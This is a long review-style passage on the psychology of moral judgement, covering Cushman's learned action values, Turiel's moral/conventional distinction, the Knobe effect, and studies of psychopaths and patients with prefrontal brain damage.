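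The system for actions learns by correcting its mistakes. After each action, it compares the value it had stored with what actually happened, and moves the stored value part of the way towards the result. Suppose that a small child has no feelings about pushing people, so that the stored value is 0. She pushes another child, who cries, and an adult scolds her. Let this result be worth −8, and suppose that she corrects half of the error each time:

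- After the first push, the value falls from 0 to −4.
- After the second, the error is another −4, so the value falls to −6.
- After the third, the error is −2, so the value falls to −7.

She now feels reluctant to push people, even if she has forgotten all three occasions. Pulling switches has mostly turned lights on and off, so its stored value is still about 0. The system attaches values mainly to actions, so it stores little or no value for doing nothing.

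As an adult, she faces the trolley. Her outcome system counts −1 for each death it predicts. If she gives the two systems equal weight and adds their values, she gets these totals:

| | Value of the outcome | Stored value of the action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −7 | −8 |
| Do not push | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Pull the switch | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Do not pull | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The outcome system scores acting higher in both cases. The action system lowers the score for pushing but not for pulling the switch. So she pulls the switch and refuses to push, as most people do. If fifty lives were at stake instead of five, not pushing would score −50 and she would push. If she gave her stored values half as much weight, pushing would score −4.5, and she would push even to save five. Cushman does not specify how much weight each system gets, so his proposal explains why people feel torn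 about the footbridge better than it predicts what a given person will do.

The proposal also explains why people object more to harm as a means than as a side effect. Cushman suggests that the action system can attach values to steps in a plan as well as to bodily movements. Someone who uses the man to stop the trolley has to aim at harming him, and adopting such aims has usually turned out badly, whereas someone who diverts the trolley only has to aim at diverting it. The proposal would also help to explain why people think it worse to poison someone than to withhold the antidote, since the system attaches values mainly to actions.

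Some of the best evidence comes from pretend harm. Cushman and colleagues asked people to do things like hit an experimenter's "leg" with a hammer. Participants knew the leg was a plastic pipe under the trousers, but their blood vessels still narrowed, which is a sign of stress. The vessels narrowed less when participants watched someone else do the same thing, or made similar movements that looked harmless. Nobody expected an injury, so participants must have been reacting to the action itself. In other studies, people who said they would hate to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save others, even when the two sets of questions were asked two years apart. How upset people would be to see a footballer break his leg predicted their judgements weakly or not at all.

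Few participants had ever attacked anyone with a hammer, so the stored values cannot all come from personal experience. Cushman replies that people also learn them by watching others and by being told what happens. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any aversion could then count as learned. Cushman also suggested a sharper test. If stored values matter, people should find it worse to push a man with their hands than to push him equally hard with their buttocks, because people rarely use their buttocks to attack each other.

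The theory does not cover everything. Cushman accepts that the aversion to incest between siblings is at least partly evolved, and that people deliberately apply explicit rules about actions, such as a ban on eating pork. Someone who refuses pork after checking the ingredients is thinking carefully to follow a rule about an action, so careful thinking does not always involve weighing consequences.

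### General machinery with moral content

If Cushman is right, the child who learned not to push people used the same procedure as a rat that learns to press a lever. That procedure, which corrects half of an error, is not specifically moral. It can produce both a reluctance to hurt people and a reluctance to touch a hot stove, which differ in what they are about.

Young and Dungan make a similar point with judgements of volume. People judge how much a glass holds by combining its height and width, but nobody infers from this that they have a separate faculty for volume. Similarly, people might judge whether an act was wrong by combining what someone intended, what she caused and who got hurt, without a separate moral faculty. They also use their understanding of intentions to play chess, and their understanding of causes to mend a lift.

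The idea of harm may be an exception. Young and Dungan suggest that it could be innate and specific to morality, since it is less obvious what else people would use it for. They mention evidence that even infants disapprove of those who hurt others. But a child also needs an idea of harm to keep away from dogs that bite. To show that the idea is specifically moral, researchers would have to find that infants respond differently to someone who hurts another person than to something that is merely dangerous.

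## Do people keep moral judgement apart from the rest of their thinking?

A mind with no special mechanism for morality could still treat moral questions as a separate class. Experiments suggest that even small children distinguish moral rules from other rules. But other experiments suggest that people's moral views affect judgements that look purely factual, such as whether somebody meant to do something or what caused a problem.

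### If the teacher allowed it

The psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought that young children see all rules alike. On Kohlberg's account, a four-year-old thinks an act is wrong if adults usually punish it. His student Elliot Turiel doubted this. In the 1970s Turiel and his colleagues, including Larry Nucci, developed a test that psychologists call the moral/conventional task. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel took the idea for his questions from philosophers' definitions of the moral, although philosophers had never agreed on one. A child hears about someone who pushes a classmate off a swing, or who wears pyjamas to school, and answers questions like these:

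- Was it wrong?
- Would it be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it?
- Would it be wrong at another school, or in another country?
- Why is it wrong?

Children typically say that hitting and stealing would be wrong whatever the teacher said, and wrong elsewhere too, because somebody gets hurt. They say that chewing gum in class is wrong only where there is a rule against it. Most children answer this way by age four. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (Kelly and Stich, 2008) lists studies that found the same pattern in Korea, Nigeria and the Virgin Islands, among Amish children and among autistic children. Psychopaths may be an exception.

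These results show that Kohlberg was wrong about young children. Turiel also concluded that morality and convention are separate domains of thought, and that a rule belongs to the moral domain if it concerns harm, justice or rights.

Hitting is usually worse than chewing gum, so children might simply be noticing how bad an act is. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported at a conference in 2002 that children stopped distinguishing the two kinds of offence when both seemed equally serious. If other researchers confirmed this result, it would damage Turiel's view. Most of his critics, however, have looked for counterexamples, either harmless acts that people treat as moral wrongs or harmful acts that they don't.

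### Wrongs without victims

Richard Shweder and his colleagues questioned Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and Christians and Jews in Chicago. Both groups condemned a man who kicks a sleeping dog. The Hindus also condemned a widow who often eats fish, and a son who gets a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father dies. They seemed to regard these as moral offences.

Turiel's group replied that the Hindus saw harm where the Americans did not. The Hindus believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation. They also believed that eating fish would arouse the widow and might lead her to have sex, which would offend her dead husband's spirit. So the Hindus and the Americans could share an idea of morality and disagree only about the facts.

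Jonathan Haidt tried to rule out this reply by describing acts that seemed harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it, and asking people whether anyone was hurt. Poorer participants in Brazil and the United States often treated such acts as moral offences even when they agreed that nobody was hurt. But Haidt asked whether the person deserved punishment, not whether an authority could make the act acceptable, and people also punish breaches of convention. Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues later asked questions much closer to Turiel's, about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many of the acts they called harmless.

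Turiel's defenders can say that people count more things as harm than researchers expect. Shaun Nichols found that people object to a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it, even if the hosts allow spitting, and he attributed this to disgust. When Edward Royzman and his colleagues repeated the experiment, they asked whether the guest's behaviour had a bad effect on anyone, and 71 per cent of participants said it did. These participants were more likely than the others to say that the hosts' permission made no difference. Royzman (2011) reports that harm, broadly understood, predicted people's answers better than negative emotion did, both for spitting and for incest between siblings.

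But wearing pyjamas to school can upset people too, which weakens this defence. Royzman answers that pyjamas upset people only because of a custom, whereas torturing a puppy would hurt it whatever anyone thought. That distinction is sensible, but it is not obvious whether the spitting guest upsets people only because of a custom.

### Harms that people excuse

Turiel's view also implies that people will condemn harmful offences whatever the authorities say and whenever the offences happen. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, noticed that researchers had tested this only with playground offences such as pulling hair, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They surveyed 1,635 adults online. Each participant read two versions of a story and said whether the act in each was OK.

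In one story, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. Depending on the version, the law and her principal either forbid spanking or allow it. In another story, a ship's officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on duty, either in 2004 or 300 years ago, when whipping was common and legal. The table gives the share of people who said the act was OK.

| Act | Allowed, or longer ago | Forbidden, or more recent |
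|---|---|---|
| Abusing commando trainees in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| Whipping a drunken sailor (300 years ago or 2004) | 51% | 10% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |
| Keeping slaves (ancient Greece and Rome or the American South) | 11% | 7% |

Some of these differences are large, but not all of them count against Turiel. Someone who thinks that spanking does the boy no wrong may still object to a teacher who breaks the law, mainly because of the disobedience rather than any harm to the boy. Rough treatment may also be useful preparation for commandos. Answers shifted less over slavery and the abuse of prisoners, which most people condemned in both versions. In most of the stories, the order in which people read the two versions also affected their answers.

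Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza defended a revised version of Turiel's view, in which people who think a harmful act is unjust or violates someone's rights judge it wrong regardless of authority or period. When the three researchers repeated part of the survey, only 16 per cent of participants condemned the modern whipping but accepted the old one, compared with 41 per cent in the original. For the commandos, the figures were the same in both surveys.

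In *On the Morality of Harm*, Stich, Fessler and Kelly reply that some rights depend on authority. For example, a 15-year-old in New Zealand had the right to hold a driving licence, and parliament could have removed that right. Sousa and his colleagues must therefore mean rights that hold everywhere and that no authority can remove. But anyone who thinks an act violates such a right will, unless badly confused, say that a teacher cannot make the act acceptable. They would say the same of an act that harmed nobody, so harm does not explain their answer.

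The reply shows that harm is not what distinguishes moral wrongs, but it does not undermine Turiel's main finding that people think some acts are wrong only because a rule forbids them, while others would be wrong anyway. People just do not seem to distinguish the two by whether an act has a victim. The philosopher Victor Kumar argues that people's answers could still identify a natural kind, as the properties of gold do, because a cluster of features can identify a kind despite exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this question remains open.

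### One system for every norm

Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, explain people's attitudes to rules without dividing the mind into moral and conventional parts. They define a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do that holds independently of any law or institution. Every known society has norms, but their content varies greatly. The Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, whereas the Yanomamö of South America admire bravado in fighting. Children reliably learn the norms of their society, and many of the differences between societies already appear by the age of seven or nine.

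Sripada and Stich infer that people are born with two linked mechanisms. The first detects signs that others punish some kind of behaviour, works out the rule and passes it to the second. The second stores the rule and motivates people to follow it and to punish anyone who breaks it. People want to do both as ends in themselves, whether or not they expect to gain anything.

An experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter supports the claim about punishment. They put 240 people into groups of four and gave each person 20 units of money to keep or invest in a group project. Each unit invested paid 0.4 units to every member. If all four invested everything, each received 32 units (80 × 0.4), but a player who kept his money while the other three invested everything ended up with 44 (20 + 60 × 0.4). Players could then pay one unit to take three from another player. They were anonymous and changed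 groups after every round, so punishing a freeloader could not benefit the punisher. Even so, 84 per cent of players punished someone at least once in six rounds.

On this model, a rule against killing and a rule about what to eat after a father's death can be stored together. Kelly and Stich compare it with a model that stores moral and conventional rules separately. If the stores are separate, the answers to Turiel's questions should go together, so a rule that no teacher can suspend should also apply everywhere and concern harm, justice or rights. If there is only one store, a rule in it will seem binding whatever the authorities say, but it may apply only to some people, such as widows, and need not concern harm. Nichols's American students separated the answers in this way. They thought spitting at dinner was wrong even if the host allowed it, but they did not think it was wrong everywhere.

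The single-system theory fits these results partly because it rules out so little. Kelly and Stich say that people also keep many rules outside the system, and that these might produce almost any pattern of answers. The theory therefore gains little support from being compatible with the results.

If Sripada and Stich are right, people have specialised machinery for norms in general, including norms about clothes and burials. Heyes (2023) challenges the view that people inherit such machinery, and *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* criticises the idea of a single norm system.

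### Is there a moral domain?

The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that people are not born with a distinction between moral norms and others. In an essay called "Morality: A Historical Invention", he accepts that all human beings have norms but holds that only some cultures have set a group of them apart as moral. Part of his evidence is that languages everywhere have ways to say that something is good or that someone must do it, but many have no word that means "moral". In *Religion and the scope of the moral domain*, Machery (2016) also reports data that conflict with both Turiel's view that religious affiliation does not affect how people distinguish moral from conventional norms and Haidt's view that it broadens the moral domain.

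The obvious reply is that people can draw a distinction without having a word for it. Three-year-olds treat hitting differently from breaking a rule about pyjamas, long before they can use the word "moral". Machery could accept that the children have noticed something about a few familiar injuries, but say this would not show that they have an idea of morality that also covers tax evasion, disloyalty and broken promises.

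Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley doubt that anything unites all these judgements. *Are moral judgments unified?* (2014) considers and rejects six things that moral judgements might have in common: their content, how they feel, their force, their form, their function and the brain mechanisms behind them. *The Disunity of Morality* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2017) compares morality to memory, which scientists once thought was a single thing. They now distinguish remembering that a bat is a mammal from remembering seeing one yesterday, and both from remembering how to ride a bike. If morality is similar, we may learn nothing about how Ruth thinks about her promise from a discovery about how people judge runaway trolleys.

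One answer is Greene's view that moral thoughts share a function. He could be right about that, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley could still be right that researchers should not generalise from one kind of moral judgement to the rest. The kinds of memory arguably share a function too, since they all preserve something from the past, yet psychologists had to study them separately to find out how they work.

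Stich's *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (2018) suggests that there is no well-motivated way to divide normative judgements into the moral and the rest. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* questions whether the distinction matters for understanding moral judgement. Kelly and Stich (2008) were more cautious, holding that the ordinary ideas of a moral rule and a conventional rule almost certainly pick out different sets of rules, but that the sets probably overlap. For example, someone who wears a clown suit to his father's funeral breaks a convention and also does something morally wrong.

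### The chairman and the environment

People usually seem to need the facts before they can make a moral judgement. If Ruth trips over someone's foot, she wants to know whether he meant to trip her before she decides whether to blame him. But an experiment published by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in 2003 suggests that people's moral judgements sometimes influence what they take the facts to be.

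In Knobe's experiment, some participants read a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. Other participants read the same story, except that the programme helps the environment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* reports that 82 per cent of those who read about the harm said the chairman brought it about intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he did not bring it about intentionally. The chairman's knowledge and indifference are the same in both stories, and the obvious difference is that harming the environment is bad and helping it is good.

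In 2008, Knobe and Ben Fraser found a similar effect in judgements about causes. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. The department lets administrative assistants take them but expects professors to buy their own. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants mostly agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did, although both had done the same thing.

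Morality also seems to affect which actions people think of as possible. Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman (2017) asked people whether various events could happen in a story. Some participants had to answer almost at once, while others had to reflect first. Those who answered quickly were more likely to call immoral acts impossible. If Ruth missed the last bus home, she might think of a taxi or a friend's sofa but never think of stealing a bicycle, so she would have no need to reject the idea.

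Even views about free will may depend on moral reactions. Nichols and Knobe asked people to imagine a universe where earlier events completely determine everything that happens. People were more willing to hold someone in that universe responsible when they read a vivid description of a terrible crime than when they considered the question in the abstract. Philosophers disagree sharply about how to interpret this result.

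### Blame, conversation or norms

Some philosophers and psychologists, including Mark Alicke and Thomas Nadelhoffer, explain such results by a desire to blame. On their view, people dislike the chairman, so they describe what he did in the way that best justifies blaming him, and this description is biased and mistaken.

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that the effect comes from how people talk. Participants may avoid saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, even if they believe it, because listeners would infer that they think he is not to blame. This is plausible for the chairman, but it does not explain Phillips and Cushman's results well. Calling a theft impossible is a strange way to condemn it, and it is hard to see why people would be more eager to avoid a misleading answer when they have less time to think.

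Knobe came to favour an explanation based on norms. People expect anyone to be at least slightly reluctant to harm the environment and at least slightly in favour of helping it. Compared with that norm, a man who doesn't care seems relatively willing to harm it and relatively unwilling to help it. Similarly, people look for the cause of a problem in whatever departed from the norm, which in the receptionist's office was the professor.

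If this is right, the norms need not be moral ones. In another of Knobe's stories, a businessman in Nazi Germany makes a change to raise profits, knowing that it will also violate a racial identification law. He doesn't care about the law. Participants tended to say that he violated it intentionally, but in a version where the change complied with the law, they tended to say that he did not comply intentionally. Presumably few participants wanted to blame him for breaking a Nazi law.

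Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe tested a case without people, in which a machine short-circuits when two wires touch its battery at the same time. The machine is designed for only one of the wires to touch the battery. Participants blamed the short circuit on the wire that was out of place, even though both were touching. Phillips and Cushman's results also suggest that the pattern extends beyond morality, because people under time pressure tended to treat irrational acts as impossible, not only immoral ones.

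The wires case is the best evidence that norms can influence judgements about causes without any moral disapproval, but it doesn't rule out that blame sometimes matters too. Somebody who is furious with the chairman may exaggerate his intentions partly out of anger. Each of the three explanations could account for some of the results.

Researchers have replicated the chairman experiment repeatedly, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a large international project that repeated 28 psychology experiments, found an effect at least as big as the original. But all three explanations predict that result, so repeating the experiment cannot show which of them is correct.

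### Telling norms apart and being influenced by them

Suppose Ruth takes both kinds of test at work. She says signing for an inspection nobody has made would be wrong even if her firm allowed it, whereas wearing trainers to work is wrong only because of the dress code. She distinguishes the two rules as Turiel would predict. Then she hears that a lift failed because its brakes were worn and a family was moving a piano. The family was within the weight limit, and the manager had skipped the inspection. She says the manager caused the accident and does not think to mention the piano.

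Ruth's answers to Turiel's questions are consistent with her explanation of the accident. The questions make her think about what a rule depends on, and she can answer them well. When she explains the accident, nobody asks her about rules, but rules still influence which facts she picks out. So she can recognise a moral norm when she thinks about it and still be unable to keep it out of her other judgements.

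The evidence counts against the idea that people first establish the facts and then use a separate moral faculty to judge them. If norms affect what people count as a cause, an intention or an option, people have already done some evaluating before they ask what is right. This supports the mechanism claim. Moral thinking may resemble other thinking because ordinary thinking about causes and possibilities is already shaped by norms, rather than because moral thinking is a neutral calculation with moral values added.

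Moral norms could still have a special influence. The cases of the wires and the Nazi law show that other norms can have similar effects, but not that those effects are equally strong. Researchers could test this by comparing a moral norm with a rule of etiquette or a safety rule that people take just as seriously. If the moral norm had more influence on judgements of cause or intention, that would be a reason to think people treat morality differently.

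## Can someone reason well in practice and badly in morals?

If people use the same processes for moral questions as for other questions, someone who is bad at moral reasoning should usually be bad at other practical reasoning too. The clever villain seems to be a counterexample. Ruth's manager may have planned his false inspection very carefully, perhaps choosing a lift that nobody had complained about, copying last year's figures with small changes, and signing the form on a day when he really was in the building. Philosophers disagree about whether such a man reasons well, and psychologists have looked for people like him.

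### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to find and take the steps that lead to whatever end a person has. It is admirable only if the end is good, and otherwise it is mere villainy. Practical wisdom includes cleverness but also requires good character, so nobody can be practically wise without being good.

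Aristotle's reason is that deliberation has to start from a goal the person thinks is worth pursuing, and vice gives people a false view of which goals are. The manager's reasoning is like a valid argument from a false premise. He starts from the thought that saving the cost of an inspection matters more than the tenants' safety, and everything he does afterwards follows from it. Aristotle allows that a bad man can calculate correctly in this way and end up with something very bad.

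Whether the manager reasons badly therefore depends on whether settling on an end is part of reasoning. Aristotle's answer is unclear. He says that people deliberate about what promotes their ends, not about the ends themselves, and that virtue makes the end right. That suggests the manager's mistake lies in his character and upbringing, although the mistake spoils all the reasoning that follows.

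The American philosopher Candace Vogler argues in *Reasonably Vicious* (2002) that a person can be bad without making any mistake in reasoning. She starts from Aquinas's remark that an action can appeal to someone because it is useful, pleasant or fitting. Unlike many of Hume's followers, she does not reduce reasons to desires. But she thinks that the order of means and ends sets the basic standard for practical reasoning, so we can fault a person's reasoning when the steps do not lead to that person's goal. The manager's steps do lead to his goal, but Aquinas could still fault him, because Aquinas believed that God had given human beings a final end which injustice frustrates. Vogler argues that without the theology, we have no systematic and uncontroversial way to show that wrongdoing is always contrary to reason.

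The word "uncontroversial" is needed because Foot's later view, that an unjust person has a defective will, doesn't rely on theology, but many philosophers reject it. Vogler's conclusion seems right, but it concerns only what is possible, and such a villain may be rare or may not exist. Whether real people reason well about everything except morality is a question for psychologists.

### Psychopaths and the rules

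Psychopaths seem the obvious people to study. They tend to be charming, impulsive and dishonest, with shallow emotions and little guilt, but their general intelligence is usually normal. Researchers often identify them with a checklist devised by the psychologist Robert Hare. The traditional threshold in North America is a score of 30 out of 40.

The psychologist James Blair predicted that psychopaths would fail Turiel's test of whether people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. He noted that many animals stop attacking when an opponent signals submission, and suggested that humans have a similar response. On his account, the sight of a frightened or sad face makes a child stop and feel bad, and after a while the thought of hitting someone has the same effect. A child without this response could learn that hitting is against the rules, but would see it as no different from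 talking in class.

In 1995 Blair put Turiel's questions to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. Unlike the other offenders, the psychopaths did not distinguish moral transgressions from breaches of convention. They were also less likely to mention the victim when explaining why an act was wrong.

But the psychopaths tended to say that even breaches of convention would be wrong whatever the authorities said, whereas Blair's theory suggests that they should have treated hitting as a mere breach of convention. Blair explained this as an attempt to seem reformed and be released sooner. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, observes that one could equally infer that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

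In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the incentive to condemn everything. They told 109 prisoners that exactly half the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to pick out those acts. Total psychopathy scores did not predict accuracy, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

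Levy objects that Blair asked offenders for their own opinion, whereas the new task required prisoners, in effect, to predict what most people would think. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community considers wrong without considering them wrong herself. The prisoners also knew that exactly half the acts belonged in each group, which would have helped them guess.

This is a good objection, and it can be tested. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study in which some participants said whether they found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. So Levy is right to separate the two, but psychopaths may not have learned everyone else's standards perfectly.

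### How big is the difference?

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined results from 27 samples with 4,376 participants. Some participants answered dilemmas like the footbridge case. Others answered Kohlberg-style questions, such as which considerations matter most when a man could steal a drug to save his dying wife.

The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral answers was 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and a statistically non-significant 0.10 for Kohlberg's kind of reasoning. It was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the overall figure may be too high.

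The analysis is strong evidence against the popular idea that psychopaths cannot follow a moral argument, but none of the studies used Turiel's questions, so it cannot settle the disagreement between Blair and his critics. It also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of a moral deficit, though an act-consequentialist would call it the right answer. Roughly nine in ten participants were students or members of the public, few of whom could have been psychopaths by Hare's standard, although the results did not differ reliably between kinds of sample.

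A small average difference could also hide larger differences on particular questions. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic with 25 non-psychopathic offenders and found that the psychopathic offenders were specifically more willing to excuse accidents. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that psychopathic traits affected people's judgements about frightening someone but had little effect on those about injuring someone. Most people have often been told that injuring others is wrong, but they may need to imagine the victim's feelings to see what is wrong with a veiled threat.

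Marshall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that psychopaths understand morality but don't care about it. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found evidence for this in 102 French students. Students with more psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do, but not in what they said was acceptable. If the same is true of psychopaths, they are like the person who troubled Hare by saying "I know it's wrong, but I don't care", and they may reason well about what is right but fail to act on it.

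### Damage to the front of the brain

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which tracked the expected number of lives saved in Shenhav and Greene's experiment, also helps to produce emotions. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues have studied people who suffered damage to it as adults. *Impaired social response reversal* (Blair and Cipolotti, 2000) describes the case of a patient known as EVR as probably the best documented. Surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. His IQ remained well above average, but he lost his job, put his savings into a disastrous business and went through two divorces.

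EVR still gave sophisticated answers to Kohlberg's moral dilemmas, and he also did well when Damasio and Jeffrey Saver tested him on practical problems. He could list ways to make a friend or resolve a quarrel, and predict how each would turn out, but said that he still wouldn't know what to do. Greene and Haidt (2002) add that patients like him are more likely to hurt themselves than to hurt other people. This doesn't make him the reverse of a clever villain, with good moral reasoning and bad practical reasoning, because he answered both moral and practical questions well but managed his own life badly.

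Later research found that such patients do answer some moral questions unusually. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 scenarios to six patients with damage to this area, 12 with damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. All six had reduced empathy and guilt, and abnormally weak skin responses to disturbing pictures.

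The patients answered like everyone else when a scenario involved no moral question, or when it involved harming someone from a distance. They also rejected selfish acts of violence or neglect, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of raising it. But in each of 13 harder cases, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, a larger share of the patients endorsed the act. Their odds of endorsing it were 4.7 times those of the healthy participants. At that ratio, if one healthy person in five would smother the baby, a little over half the patients would.

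*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* lists other studies that found the same pattern, which suggests the result does not depend on these six people. It is less clear that the patients reason badly about morality. Many philosophers think one should sacrifice one life to save several, and the patients may have agreed with them because they had no strong feeling against it. The scenarios also ended with "Would you…?", which asks what a person would do rather than whether it would be right. Tassy's students gave different answers to those two questions.

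The way the patients treat intentions is better evidence of a moral mistake. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they tend to judge an act mainly by its outcome. If someone poisons a colleague's coffee but the colleague never drinks it, the patients are likely to judge the poisoner too leniently. Most people who favour saving the greater number would still blame the poisoner.

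### Trouble with prudence

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game to measure what had gone wrong in patients like EVR. Players draw cards from four decks. In two of the decks, every card pays $100, but occasional penalties total $1,250 over ten cards, so the player loses $250. In the other two, every card pays $50 and the penalties total $250 over ten cards, so the player gains $250. Healthy people gradually move to the decks that pay less per card, but the patients kept returning to the decks that lost them money.

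The patients may ignore the future, or they may be unable to unlearn a preference for the bad decks, which pay well at the start. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later rearranged the cards so that the large losses came early, patients with the same kind of damage played normally. On either explanation the problem has nothing to do with morality, since a player's choice of deck affects nobody else.

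The same patients also behave unusually in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do. This costs them money, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have become coldly calculating. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the damage dulls sympathy and guilt but leaves people quick to anger when provoked.

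Psychopaths also have trouble looking after themselves. Many have difficulty learning to avoid punishment, and Blair's *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* links this to how they treat other people. On Blair's account, a child learns not to hit others because the victim's distress works as a punishment, so someone who learns poorly from punishment will also learn poorly from other people's distress.

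In the example of the child who learns not to push people, three pushes brought the stored value down to −7. If the other child's crying is worth only −2 to her instead of −8, the same procedure takes the value to −1, then −1.5, then −1.75, leaving her only slightly reluctant to push people. If burns also have little effect on her, she will be slow to learn about the stove, and her weak response to bad outcomes will have made her both careless and cruel.

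This account also has to explain why patients like EVR seldom become cruel. Perhaps people need the learning process to acquire an aversion to hurting others, but not to keep it. EVR had 35 years to learn before his operation. Greene and Haidt mention two people who suffered similar damage in early childhood whose antisocial behaviour was much more like a psychopath's. Their cases fit this explanation, although two people are a very small sample.

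### What the cases show about reason

Psychopaths became important in philosophy because they seem to test moral rationalism. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that they count against the psychological version of it, on which people make moral judgements by using reason. Relying on Blair's experiment, he held that psychopaths' moral judgement is defective although their reasoning is not, and that they lack an emotional response to suffering. Nichols also asked students about a murderer who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Most thought the murderer really understood that it was wrong. This counts against the view that nobody can make a moral judgement without being moved by it.

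Blair, Marsh and colleagues (2006), in *Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality*, agree that psychopaths are a strong challenge to rationalism. But Nichols did not think Blair's original theory was enough to explain moral judgement. People are upset by the distress an earthquake causes, but nobody thinks the earthquake did anything wrong. Nichols concluded that people also need rules about how to behave, and that emotion gives some of those rules their special force.

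Heidi Maibom replied in 2005 that psychopaths do not reason well. To follow Kant's test, a person has to notice what she is proposing to do, compare it with her other aims, and stick to a goal long enough to take the steps it requires. Psychopaths often abandon their plans on a whim and, when pursuing a reward, tend to miss information that should make them stop. Maibom thinks these failures could explain their immorality, as a Kantian would expect.

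She is right that Nichols cannot take their rationality for granted. But EVR was at least as bad at running his life, and many impulsive people who never finish anything are kind to their friends. Poor practical reasoning does not seem enough to make someone callous.

Jeanette Kennett defended rationalism in 2002 by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling. If moral concern came from empathy, Kennett argued, they should be as indifferent to other people as psychopaths are. Yet many are conscientious, and some work out explicitly what they owe others because they cannot rely on sensing it. Kennett concluded that moral concern depends on caring about acting for good reasons, much as Kant thought, and that psychopaths lack this.

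If "empathy" means being good at reading minds, the comparison shows that a person can be moral without it, but the word can also mean being upset when others suffer. Blair and colleagues report that autistic children pass Turiel's test, and they think a child can learn to dislike hurting people without being able to work out what others are thinking. An autistic woman who misses the signs that she has hurt a friend, and is miserable when the friend tells her, has the response Nichols considers essential. Kennett's case is stronger for duties that involve nobody's distress. If the same woman insists on returning an overpayment that her employer would never have noticed, sympathy does not explain much.

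The difficulty learning from punishment does not settle the argument, because both sides can explain it. Nichols can call it an emotional weakness, since punishment works by making people feel bad. Maibom can call it a weakness in practical reasoning, since a good practical reasoner changes course when things go badly. It also does not count against Kant's authority claim, since he could accept that imperfect people need feelings to learn how to act morally.

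### The missing villain

None of these groups clearly contains the person Vogler describes, who manages her own affairs well and goes wrong only in how she treats others. One reason may be where researchers look. A psychopath who plans carefully and controls his temper is less likely to go to prison, so prison studies tend to include the imprudent ones. Studies of students include people who have stayed out of trouble, but they rely on questionnaires, and a student who scores high on one may only be a little colder than average.

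A person's total score on the checklist may also hide differences between people. *Rational, emotional, or both* reports that separate components of psychopathy were associated with opposite kinds of answers to moral dilemmas. A cold, patient person and a hot-headed one could get the same total score, although only the first resembles Aristotle's clever man.

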